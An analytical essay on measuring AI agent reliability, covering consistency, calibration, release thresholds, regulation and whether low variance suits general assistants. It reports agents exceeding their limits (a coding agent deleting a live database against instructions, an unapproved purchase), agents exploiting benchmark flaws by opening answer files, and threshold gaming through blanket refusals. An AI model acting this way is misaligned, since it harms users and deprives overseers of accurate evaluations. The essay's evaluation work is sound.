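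The second premise is that testers can measure the missing facts before release. Rabanser and colleagues made the most detailed attempt, with twelve measures in four groups. The version of their paper published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning uses the corrected formula for outcome consistency.

| Dimension | Measures | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Results; types of action; order of actions; use of resources | Five runs of each task |
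| Robustness | Tool faults; changes of data format; rewording | Share of its normal accuracy that an agent keeps |
| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score | The agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100 after a task |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a violation; severity of violations | GPT-4o reads the record of the run |

An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination, measured by AUROC, is how well its confidence ratings separate successes from failures. An agent that reports 70% every time and succeeds 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use its ratings to decide which answers to check. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination.

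The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each attempted 165 tasks from GAIA and the 26 airline tasks in τ-bench with no known errors. To test robustness, Rabanser and colleagues made each tool call fail with 20% probability, changed the names and formats of data fields, and reworded each task five times in the style of real users, with typos and abbreviations.

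Rabanser and colleagues calculate an agent's overall reliability score by averaging its scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave out safety because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe 1% of the time could still have a high average. They treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard constraint.

That is a sensible choice, but the safety score is an average. It equals 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations, where a minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and the worst kind has 1. An agent that commits the worst kind of violation on 1% of tasks therefore gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits a minor violation on 4% of tasks. A company that wants a hard constraint should count severe violations separately.

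The test is also too small to detect rare failures. Running 26 airline tasks five times each gives 130 trials. Even if these trials were independent and none contained a severe violation, the true rate of severe violations could be as high as 2.3%.

### Small gains over 24 months

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and very small ones on GAIA. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's website, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

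Progress was uneven across the measures behind the average. Calibration improved noticeably, and the newest models committed far fewer violations, though incorrect charges and refunds were still the most common. Outcome consistency improved little. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but stayed level or worsened on GAIA, where the models became better at estimating how often they would succeed but not at recognising their failures. Most agents coped well with tool faults and changed data formats, but the effect of rewording varied widely.

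Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task, so they vary more between runs. Smaller models may also be consistent because they fail the same tasks repeatedly. The least accurate agent on the website succeeded on 16.7% of tasks and scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, the fifth-highest of the 15. At that accuracy, no agent can score below about 0.44.

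Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models don't offer that setting and ran with their developers' defaults. The older models therefore had less random variation than many of the newer ones, which may also have made consistency appear to improve less than it did.

The study's results exclude the GPT-6 models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Princeton had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8. The finding of slow progress applies to models released up to mid-2026 and may or may not hold for these later ones.

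### Whether reliability is redundant

Two models with the same imperfect accuracy can differ as Models A and B do, or one may do much worse when users reword their requests. A model that is always right is perfectly consistent, and it is perfectly calibrated if it always reports full confidence. Rabanser and colleagues argue that accuracy ensures reliability only in this perfect case, which agents are far from reaching on realistic tasks. They compare it with the point that a perfectly accurate classifier is also perfectly fair, which is true but doesn't help anyone assess the classifiers in use.

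The scores on their website partly support the sceptic. Across the 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship, so an agent's accuracy predicts its overall reliability quite well.

Some of this correlation comes from how the score is calculated. If an agent always reports 100% confidence, its Brier score equals its failure rate, so its predictability score equals its accuracy. Higher accuracy therefore directly raises the overall score, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of accuracy.

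Outcome consistency has a much weaker correlation with accuracy, about 0.43. Two agents with an accuracy of about 50% had consistency scores of 0.55 and 0.67. After correction for the small number of runs, these scores correspond to two runs of the same task giving different results about 28% of the time for the first agent and 21% for the second. For the three agents with accuracies of 79% to 80%, this rate varied less, from about 8% to 12%.

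*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) also supports the sceptic. It applies the same measures to CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers, after accuracy had become too high to separate the best agents. The most accurate agent also had the most consistent results and token use. But average reported confidence was only 32.1%, far below the average pass rate of 93%. An operator that sent every low-confidence answer to staff would have had them check many correct answers.

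The redundancy objection therefore fails in general, but it does apply to the single overall score. An operator who already knows a model's accuracy will learn more from outcome consistency and the agent's confidence ratings than from a score that averages all the measures.

### Whether the measures predict real failures

A precise measure may not predict what happens after release. Rabanser and colleagues examine three incidents: Replit's coding agent deleted a live database despite instructions not to, OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's approval, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. They conclude that their measures could have revealed each weakness beforehand. For the chatbot, they point to poor calibration and different answers to the same question.

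This argument relies on hindsight because it matches measures to incidents that had already happened. Stronger evidence would come from scoring many agents before release and checking whether low scorers later caused more incidents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which recommends repeated runs as a release test, has a similar gap. Its support for pass^*k* comes from τ-bench alone, and it acknowledges that this doesn't show that results on a company's own tasks will predict reliability in live use.

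A test with only a few repeated runs will also pass many unreliable agents. If a rule requires five successes in five runs of a task, an agent with a 90% chance of success on each run will meet it 59% of the time. To be 95% confident that the success rate is above 99%, the company needs about 300 runs without a failure.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) proposes that testers report the worst result across all runs and the average of the worst 20%, on the grounds that engineers have to respond to the worst case, not the mean. The worst result is easy to understand, but it can only get worse as testers add runs, so they must compare agents on the same number of runs. The worst 20% of 20 runs is only four runs, which can reveal common failures but not rare ones.

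The second premise is therefore only partly true. Testers can measure consistency well with enough runs, and they can find frequent severe failures, but nobody has yet shown that a particular score on these measures predicts fewer incidents.

### What a threshold costs

The third premise requires that the harm a threshold prevents outweighs the benefits it blocks. A strict rule can block a model that would improve on current practice. Suppose an airline's staff decide 92% of refund requests correctly, and an agent has a 95% chance of being right on any request. The agent's outcome consistency is 0.81, so a rule that requires 0.9 would block it. If the staff's errors are also random, the staff would score about 0.71, but companies seldom give their employees the same test.

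More human review is one way to meet a strict target. *READY or Not* (2026) studied this with 16 systems and 750 cases from the clinical benchmark CliniCARE-Bench. A system decides a case alone if a signal, such as its confidence, is above a cut-off, and otherwise a person reviews it. Overall reliability is the average of the system's success rate on the cases it decides and the reviewer's on the rest, weighted by the number of cases. *READY or Not* assumes that reviewers are right 90% of the time. Since every system did worse than that at every cut-off, overall reliability could not exceed 90%.

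Small increases in the accuracy target can require much more human review. As a simplified example, suppose the agent is right on 85% of the cases it keeps, wherever the company sets the cut-off, and reviewers are right on 90% of the cases they take. People must then review 40% of cases to reach 87% accuracy overall, 60% to reach 88%, and 80% to reach 89%. To reach 90%, they must review everything, and the agent saves no work. A useful confidence signal would reduce the amount of review, because the agent would keep the cases it was most likely to get right. If the agent reports only a few confidence levels, the company has few cut-offs to choose from.

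A threshold is easier to justify when it names the harm it should prevent. A limit on wrong refunds above $500 directly protects an airline and its customers. A minimum level of outcome consistency protects them only indirectly, and could favour an agent that always refuses valid claims.

### Minimum results for financial agents

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a September 2026 working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues sponsored by the non-profit MLCommons, proposes a standard document that a bank would issue for each agent it uses. Each profile covers one deployment, meaning a model together with its tools, permissions and controls. It states how independently the agent works, in what setting, which actions it may and may not take, and what contains it if it fails.

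Each profile includes minimum results called floors, which the agent either meets or fails. If it fails a safety floor, the bank can't issue the profile, however good the agent's average performance is. Hsu and colleagues also don't combine the individual measures into one score.

One example in the draft is a coding agent that may propose changes to a bank's software but may not merge them. During the test it must not attempt a catastrophic action or leave a tool in a state that nobody can repair. It must also recognise requests outside its permitted work at a rate above a "mandatory threshold", for which the draft gives no number.

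How strict a floor of zero catastrophic attempts is depends on the number of test runs. An agent that makes such an attempt in 1% of runs has a 90% chance of passing a ten-run test but only a 5% chance of passing a 300-run test, so a bank that tests more thoroughly is more likely to have to reject the same agent. The rule therefore needs a minimum number of runs, and Hsu and colleagues list the right number among their open research questions. They also leave open which measures best predict real incidents.

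Banks are not required to use these profiles. Hsu and colleagues note that in April 2026 the US banking agencies issued guidance that excluded generative AI and agents from model risk management, the existing process for checking banks' models.

### Targets in aviation and industry

Rabanser and colleagues report that aviation has a target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, with less demanding targets for less severe failures. They also summarise the strictest level of IEC 61508, a standard for industrial safety systems, as a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000. These rules limit how often a failure may happen according to how severe it is, which average accuracy can't do.

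Testing alone could never establish the aviation figure, because a tester would need about 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophe, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight, to be 95% confident that the rate was low enough. Aviation standards therefore also require evidence about how engineers designed the system, and specify the conditions in which it will operate.

Rabanser and colleagues explain why developers can't simply copy such targets for language models. A failure rate requires a definition of failure, and it's unclear whether an agent that reaches the right result by breaking a rule has failed. It also requires a known pattern of use, but an agent may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance. Finally, it assumes fixed operating conditions, but an agent's conditions change as software and users change. The comparison with aviation therefore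 supports setting separate limits for severe failures, but developers can't use it to decide what those limits should be.

### The wording of the EU AI Act

*Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design what the Act calls high-risk systems so that they achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Developers must also state each system's accuracy in its instructions.

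This wording probably doesn't require an agent to give the same answer every time. The words "in those respects" refer to accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, so an agent that approves valid refunds 90% of the time this year and next year arguably performs consistently. Robustness might still cover large differences between repeated runs, since the Commission's summary mentions resilience to "errors, inconsistencies and faults". The European Commission's *Recital 74*, an explanatory passage of the Act, says the right level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, but neither text sets a number.

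The rule does not apply yet because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed it, according to the National Law Review. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in areas such as employment, education and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). An airline's refund agent does not obviously belong to either group.

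Technical standards might eventually turn the wording into tests. Developers whose systems meet such standards can presume they comply with the law. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. The others are still in development after two missed deadlines.

### System cards as evidence

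Developers publish safety reports called system cards with many new models. Hsu and colleagues say a bank can use such a report as supporting evidence but not as a substitute for testing its own deployment, because the developer tested the model with different tools and under different conditions. An agent with read-only access in a test environment poses a different risk from one with access to live accounts.

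Rounding can hide rare failures in these reports. The 0.0% that Reichherzer and colleagues cite from the report on GPT-6 Astra could stand for any rate below 0.05%, which could mean as many as almost 500 failures in a million runs. Developers could avoid this by publishing the number of failures with the numbers of runs and tasks.

### Testing again after an update

A release decision applies to one version of a system, and an update can make the evidence for that decision out of date. In the profile for the bank's coding agent, approval lasts one month, or until someone makes a material change to the model, tools or controls. A bank would then have to retest the agent, but it may not know about every change an outside provider makes to a model.

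*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for this situation that needs only the ability to send prompts. The auditor gives the same prompts to the approved model and the current one, and a program scores each reply from 0 to 1, for example for toxic language. An auditor who simply compared the scores after every batch and stopped at the first apparent difference would eventually raise a false alarm.

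The test avoids this by treating the evidence as a series of bets, starting with a stake of 1. Before each batch of prompts, a small neural network trained on the earlier batches predicts how the two models' scores will differ. A correct prediction multiplies the stake by more than 1, and a wrong one multiplies it by less than 1. The auditor reports a change when the stake reaches 20. If the two models behave alike, no betting strategy increases the stake on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

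If the bets increased the stake by 3% per prompt, for example, the auditor would need about 100 prompts. The auditor can also set a tolerance, which reduces the stake slightly at each step so that only changes above a chosen size cause an alarm.

Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three small models from 2023 and 2024 and saved ten altered versions of each. For Llama 3, the test detected almost 80% of the least changed versions within 2,000 samples, and larger changes took only hundreds of prompts to detect. The false alarm rate stayed below 5% when they compared a model with itself using different sampling seeds.

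The test compares the overall distribution of scores, so it would miss an update that fixed some requests and broke an equal number of others. It would also need far more than hundreds of prompts to detect a rise in the rate of severe failures from one in a million to one in 10,000.

Comparing two versions task by task can show which results changed. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves on every run, on some runs or on none. It then applies McNemar's test, which considers only the tasks that enter or leave the group solved on every run. Suppose an update causes 12 tasks to leave that group and 3 to enter it. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time. The test finds no significant difference when equal numbers of tasks enter and leave, but the operator can still see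 both counts and read the list of tasks that the new version no longer solves every time.

### Gaming a threshold

Once a score determines whether a company can release a product, its developers have a reason to raise the score in the easiest way available. An agent that refuses every difficult request will have higher outcome consistency because it fails those requests every time. Deterministic serving can also raise consistency without correcting any errors. An agent that always reports its average success rate as its confidence will look well calibrated, although its ratings don't show which answers are more likely to be correct.

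If a company repeats a test until the agent passes, the agent may pass by luck. An agent with a 30% chance of meeting the threshold by luck on each attempt has an 83% chance of doing so at least once in five independent attempts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that a company record its release rule before testing begins and keep the whole configuration fixed during the test. The company should also record every attempt to prevent selective reporting.

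An agent can benefit from a flaw in the test even if nobody intends to cheat. When the Princeton team checked their GAIA tests, they found that agents could open a file containing the answers, recognise the benchmark from folder names, and visit websites that had copied the answers. They fixed these flaws for the published version. Hsu and colleagues propose that independent assessors use hidden scenarios and replace them regularly, which would make memorised answers less useful.

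A release decision should require limited permissions and monitoring after release as well as a threshold score, because developers can find ways to raise the score without reducing the risk. Those controls protect users even when this happens.

### Why requirements rise with autonomy

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable when it acts alone. A person who checks an assistant's work can catch an error before it has any effect. In one case they describe, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. No employee checked the answer before the customer saw it, and a tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages.

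A model can be less reliable if people review its decisions, but only if the reviewers stay attentive. Suppose an agent makes the wrong decision on 10% of refunds. If an employee catches nine out of ten errors, 1% of customers get a wrong decision. If the employee gets used to good suggestions and catches only three out of ten, 7% do.

Hsu and colleagues therefore classify an agent by what its reviewers do. Their scale has five levels, from an agent that only makes suggestions to one that acts without waiting for approval. Banks would check how long employees take to approve proposals and how often they change or reject them. They would also insert wrong but harmless proposals to measure how many the employees catch. If the employees approve nearly everything by reflex, the agent counts as more autonomous than its official settings suggest and needs stronger evidence.

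An agent's risk depends only partly on its autonomy. Judged by the actions alone, Hsu and colleagues consider an agent that reads files without supervision less dangerous than one that prepares bank transfers for an employee to approve with a single click. They also think a fully autonomous agent with a tested way to stop safely may be safer than one that relies on an inattentive person to take over. An airline could reasonably let an agent answer seat-map questions unsupervised at a level of reliability far too low for issuing refunds, even with an employee clicking "approve".

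## Whether low unpredictability is a coherent goal for a general assistant

An airline can set one standard for seat-map questions and another for refunds because it decides what its agent does. The developer of a general assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, releases one model for almost any request. The developer may want that model to be less unpredictable, but "unpredictable" can refer to at least three different faults: text that changes when someone repeats a request, results that vary between runs, and failures that nobody could foresee.

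### Determinism, low variance and predictability

Determinism only helps people predict the output when an input is repeated exactly. For example, a hash function, which websites use to store passwords in scrambled form, always turns the same password into the same string of characters. But changing one letter changes the whole string, and nobody can tell what the new string will be without running the function.

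A fair die is the opposite case. Nobody can predict the next throw, but 6,000 throws will produce about 1,000 sixes, and rarely fewer than 940 or more than 1,060, so a casino can plan around the total.

A short formula connects low variance with predictability. Suppose a model passes a task with probability *p*, and someone who knows the task but hasn't seen the run forecasts success with confidence *c*. The result is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The squared distance between the forecast and the result is, on average,

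*p*(1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)².

Averaged over tasks, *p*(1 − *p*) is the within-task variance, which is the lowest average error a forecaster of this kind can achieve. The other part, (*c* − *p*)², is the error from not knowing how often the model passes the task. Lowering the variance does not reduce this error, as the hypothetical Models A and B show.

| Case | Within-task variance | Best available forecast | Average squared error |
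|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, operator knows which tasks it can solve | 0 | 100% or 0%, depending on the task | 0 |
| Model A, operator has found no pattern | 0 | 60% for every task | 0.24 |
| Model B | 0.24 | 60% for every task | 0.24 |

Without that pattern, Model A is no easier to predict on new tasks than Model B.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

The average squared error in the table is the Brier score. For pass/fail results it runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Testers also measure calibration and discrimination separately.

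To measure calibration, a tester groups forecasts with similar confidence, measures the gap between the average confidence and the success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Rabanser and colleagues describe a software team that automatically blocks a code change when an agent is more than 85% confident that the change contains a bug. The team later finds that warnings given with 90% confidence were right only 55% of the time, a gap of 35 points. The rule has blocked dozens of good changes.

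Rabanser and colleagues compare an agent that reports 70% confidence every time with one that reports 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. The table assumes both are right 70% of the time. It measures discrimination by AUROC, which is 0.5 when all of an agent's confidence ratings are the same.

| Confidence ratings | Average calibration gap | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
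| Always 70% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 95% when right, 30% when wrong | 0.125 | 1 | 0.029 |

They say the agent with varied ratings has both good calibration and good discrimination, but its calibration is worse than the other agent's, since its 95% ratings are always right and its 30% ratings are always wrong. It is still far more useful, because an operator can send every low-rated case to staff and catch every error. A release rule based on calibration alone would choose the less useful agent.

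The timing of a forecast also matters. In the Princeton study, agents rated their confidence after finishing the task. Such a rating helps an employee decide which drafts to check, but it comes too late if the agent has already paid the refund.

### Forecasts made before the model answers

Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *PredictaBoard*, tested whether a program, which they call an assessor, can predict a model's success from the question alone. Their motivating example is a self-driving system that always detects pedestrians by day but often fails at night. They consider it safer than one that fails less often but at random, because the driver knows when to take over.

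Pacchiardi and colleagues trained assessors on part of the MMLU-Pro exam to predict whether a particular model would answer a question correctly, then tested them on another part. Each assessor converted the question's text into numbers and applied a standard statistical method to them. Combining four ways of converting the text, three statistical methods and 41 models gave 492 model-assessor pairs. Most did little better or worse than chance, and the best had an AUROC of about 0.7.

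Ranking models only by how well an assessor predicts their results would put a model that always fails in first place, since its results are perfectly predictable. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore let the assessor reject questions, and measure the largest share it can keep while the model reaches a required accuracy on the kept questions. They call this share the "predictably valid region". If an assessor keeps 40 of 100 questions and the model gets 38 of those right, the region is at least 40% at a required accuracy of 95%. For Model A, the region would be 60% at a required accuracy of 100%, provided the assessor knew the pattern. For Model B, it would be zero at any required accuracy above 60%, apart from luck.

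The best pairs did well when the required accuracy was 80%, which was not a hard test because the most accurate model already got 75% right without any rejections. At 90% the region shrank sharply, and above 95% it was close to zero for every assessor. The best pair often changed with the required accuracy. The regions were also smaller on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks that the assessors had not trained on.

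The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the assessors were simple programs that were given only the question. A better assessor might find patterns that these missed. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept this, and say that how predictable a model is depends on how good its assessors are. They also cite a 2024 test by Nicholas Carlini in which people did only slightly better than chance at predicting when GPT-4 would succeed. A release rule that requires predictability would have to specify who makes the forecast and what information they have, because the same model can be predictable to its developer's software and unpredictable to the person using it.

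### How often models guess

An assistant can also warn its user by declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of factual knowledge made for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. The test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics and measured whether models recognised the gaps in their knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page describes a revised version that leaves out questions that had become too easy.

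Artificial Analysis calculates its "hallucination rate" by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined or only partly answered. The rate is roughly how often the model guesses when it doesn't know. The figures for OpenAI's models come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the figure for Claude is calculated from its published scores.

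| Model and effort setting | Guessing rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | about 57% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum | 55% |
| LFM3-1.7B | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 4% |

A model can have a high guessing rate and still get most of its answers right. Claude Fable 5.2 got 79% of the questions right, the highest share of any model, and about 12% wrong. When it gave an answer that was clearly right or wrong, it was right about 87% of the time. Its guessing rate is high because it guessed on more than half of the few questions it didn't know.

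A model can also have a low guessing rate without answering many questions correctly. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, whose name indicates about a billion parameters. A model that declined every question would score 0%. Artificial Analysis limits this problem in its overall index by counting accuracy separately and giving it twice the weight of the guessing rate (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*).

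The test runs each question once, so it can't show whether the model would guess on the same questions every time. GPT-6.2 Astra might always guess on 59% of the questions it doesn't know and always decline the rest, or it might have a 59% chance of guessing on each. A user could learn to avoid certain subjects only in the first case.

### The argument that low variance is an incoherent goal

To calculate variance, a tester needs a rule for which requests count as the same, a rule for which answers count as the same, and a mix of tasks to average over. An airline can take these from its refund policy, its database and its records of past requests. A general assistant has no single policy, database or set of customers. According to the incoherence argument, "low variance" therefore has no definite meaning for such an assistant.

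Changing only the mix of tasks can reverse which of two models has the lower average variance, so comparing them requires choosing a mix. Suppose Model H has a within-task variance of 0.02 on refund requests and 0.20 on programming, while Model J has 0.10 on both. If 80% of requests are about refunds and the rest are about programming, the average is 0.056 for Model H and 0.10 for Model J. If 80% are about programming instead, Model H's average rises to 0.164 and Model J's stays at 0.10.

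The two rules for sameness are harder to supply for some requests than for others.

Unpredictability is easy to define for refund requests. Two claims are the same if their facts are equivalent under the policy, and two decisions are the same if the customer gets the same amount of money.

The same medical question can call for different answers. The answer to "Can I take ibuprofen?" may be yes for a healthy adult and no for someone who said earlier in the conversation that she is eight months pregnant. It is also unclear when two answers count as the same. Both may advise a small dose with food, while only one mentions the risk of stomach bleeding. Doctors can write rules for this. HealthBench, an OpenAI test listed by Artificial Analysis, grades 5,000 health conversations against criteria written by physicians. But two replies can earn equal marks by meeting different criteria, so these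 rules still leave some choice about what counts as agreement.

Someone who asks an assistant for ten café names, and then asks again, wants ten new names that are about as good as the first ten. An assistant can therefore do its job well with low variance in quality and high variance in content.

Consistency can hide a fault in how an assistant answers a contested political question, such as whether the government should raise the minimum wage. One assistant might argue for a rise half the time and against it half the time. Another might always argue for a rise, and a third might always present the main arguments on both sides. A rule against high variance would reject only the first assistant, and would accept the second even though it pushes millions of users in the same direction.

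Some requests are ambiguous. "Book a table for next Friday", said on a Monday, might mean in four days or in eleven. If 70% of people mean four days, an assistant that always assumes so is right 70% of the time. An assistant that picks four days in 70% of runs and eleven in the rest is right only 58% of the time, so less variation is better in this case. But an assistant that always asks which Friday the person means would do better than either, and it would get the same consistency score as the one that always assumes four days.

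Finally, if someone asks for a random number from 1 to 10, the assistant should vary its answer, and two runs should agree only 10% of the time. An assistant that always answers 7 would pass any test that marks replies one at a time, because 7 is an acceptable answer. A tester would find the fault only by collecting, say, 100 replies and seeing that they are all 7s instead of about ten of each number.

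An assistant that refuses all six requests would be perfectly consistent. It would also be easy to predict and would never guess.

### How much the argument proves

The argument is weaker than it seems, because a general assistant's average accuracy also depends on the mix of tasks and on a rule for which answers are right. Once a tester has used that rule to mark each run as a pass or a fail, they need no further rule to check whether repeated runs agree. Because accuracy depends on these choices, testers report it one benchmark at a time, and they can do the same for variance.

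The more serious difference is that lower variance, unlike higher accuracy, is not always better, other things being equal. A developer wants less variation in refund decisions and more in suggested café names. An average over both combines variation that the developer wants to reduce with variation that it wants to keep, so a lower average could mean more consistent refund decisions or more repetitive café names.

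A tester could fix the measure by specifying the right spread of answers to each request and measuring how far the assistant departs from it. The right spread would be a single decision for the refund request and an equal chance of each number for the request to pick a random number from 1 to 10. This goal is coherent, but specifying the right spread for every request would already describe everything the assistant should do, so a separate goal of low variance would add nothing.

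### The case for variability

Joshi and colleagues object to deterministic output as a general aim. They argue that a language model gives a probability to every possible reply, and that reducing this distribution to one fixed reply hides how uncertain the model is and what else it can do. They support this with four experimental findings. Each needs separate assessment, because evidence against greedy decoding is not necessarily evidence against low variance.

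On instruction-following tests, scoring a single greedy answer underestimated both the models' abilities and their fragility. Models that looked perfectly reliable on the standard wording often failed when the wording or order changed. This is a good reason to test several samples and wordings, but it doesn't count against low variance as a goal, because a model with steady results across wordings would not have shown the problem.

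Joshi and colleagues also looked at abilities that appear suddenly as models get larger. Success rates rose sharply with random sampling, but the rises almost vanished when they scored only greedy answers. This could happen if a small model finds the right answer in 1% of runs and a larger one in 40%, while the greedy answer is wrong for both. Greedy scoring can also create a sharp rise. If there are two possible one-word answers and the probability of the right one rises gradually from 45% to 55%, greedy accuracy jumps from 0% to 100%. The finding is therefore about how to measure ability, not how consistent an assistant should be.

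Methods that compare several lines of reasoning did much worse when Joshi and colleagues made the model deterministic. Under greedy decoding the lines are all the same, so there is nothing to compare. These methods use variation among the lines to make the final answer more consistent. If each line is independently right 80% of the time, a majority of five is right 94% of the time, and the within-task variance falls from 0.16 to about 0.055. Determinism doesn't require greedy decoding, however. If a server returns the same text for the same seed, an engineer can use five different seeds to get five different lines of reasoning, and can reproduce those five later.

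On safety, they found that deterministic tests underestimate rare harmful replies, which agrees with the results from sampling each request 10,000 times. They add that once someone finds an attack on a deterministic model, it works every time. This is a drawback, but random sampling gives little protection against someone who keeps trying.

None of the four findings is evidence against steady results. Joshi and colleagues recommend semantic stability, which they say includes safety. They also point out that stability matters more when a model is in use, because people normally run it once per request and can't average over many runs. They make a strong case against judging a model by a single greedy answer, or serving it that way. Their case also supports low variance wherever a task has a definite result.

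The argument about hidden uncertainty does apply to low variance itself. Disagreement between runs can warn an operator of an error, so a developer who trains a model to agree with itself without making it more accurate removes that warning.

### When everyone gets the same answer

Giving the same reply every time also has a drawback that no single user can see. If 30 students each ask for an essay topic and the assistant always suggests the same good one, every student is satisfied, but the teacher receives 30 essays on one subject. Scoring replies one at a time would not reveal this problem.

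Measuring the quality of ideas won't reveal this either. The originality scores in the plastic-bottle study by Haase and colleagues, for example, don't measure how many different ideas people would receive. A hundred runs could have equal scores because they all contain the same idea or because they contain a hundred different, equally original ones. To measure variety, a tester has to compare the replies with each other, such as by counting the distinct ideas in 100 runs.

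Using models from several developers would help only if the models differ in what they suggest. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models share errors on multiple-choice questions, but this is weak evidence about whether they suggest the same essay topics or café names.

### Letting each user choose the weights

Rabanser and colleagues respond to the objection that consistency is not always desirable by saying that users can weight each measure to suit their purpose, leave it out, or treat it as information instead of a target. For example, an automated system that builds and tests software should produce identical outputs from identical inputs, but a brainstorming tool need not. They also acknowledge that training a model for consistency may discourage the exploration it needs to discover new strategies.

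Letting each operator choose the weights works well for an operator with one job to fill, but it rules out a single pass mark for a model that everyone uses. Suppose a model scores 0.9 for consistency and 0.6 for predictability, and the pass mark is 0.75. An operator who gives consistency 70% of the weight gets 0.81 and accepts the model, while one who gives predictability 70% gets 0.69 and rejects it. If the developer can choose the weights after seeing the scores, the pass mark does little to constrain the decision to release.

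Rabanser and colleagues describe sampling temperature as the control that trades consistency for creativity. Developers are withdrawing that setting, so many users can no longer adjust it. They can still write a prompt asking for variety, but the result then depends on how well the model follows the instruction.

A developer can still use two kinds of release criterion. It can set separate standards for different jobs and state which standards the model meets. It can also set limits on harms that are unwanted in every job, such as deleting a database, which better brainstorming would not justify.

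### Three narrower goals

One option for a developer who can't define low unpredictability for everything is to aim for stable results on bounded tasks, which have a written definition of success. Examples include refunds, bookings and many programming jobs. The developer can measure stability with pass^*k* or outcome consistency and also set a minimum accuracy. This goal is coherent and useful, but it doesn't cover open requests, and good results on 50 bounded tasks are limited evidence about how the model will do on another.

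When an assistant is asked for random numbers, the right goal is for its output frequencies to be stable and correct. Comparing frequencies before and after an update can also show whether the update has changed how often the assistant refuses requests or favours one side of a political question. Measuring these frequencies precisely takes many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the approval rate for a certain refund from 60% to 50%, a tester needs about 390 runs before the change and 390 after it. Stable frequencies are also too weak a standard for refunds, because they allow customers with identical claims to get different decisions.

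Reliable warning of failure requires less of the tester, who needs a definition of success but no rule for which requests or answers are the same. It also suits requests for which the other goals work badly. For example, an assistant can tell someone that a medical question depends on facts it doesn't have, or ask which Friday they mean. Suppose an assistant would get 90 of 100 questions right, and it flags 15, including 8 of the 10 it would get wrong. It then gets 83 of the remaining 85 right, or about 98%, but people have to check seven flagged answers that were correct.

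Of the three, this goal covers the widest range of an assistant's work, though it is of little use to someone who wants café names. It is also far from being met. The assessors in *PredictaBoard* were weak, the agents in the Princeton study became no better at recognising their own failures on GAIA, and three of the most capable models of November 2026 guessed on more than half of the factual questions they could not answer. A capable model can guess much less often, as the two Gemini models did with rates of 4%. A developer could therefore reasonably set a limit on guessing before release, provided it also sets a minimum share of questions the model must get right.
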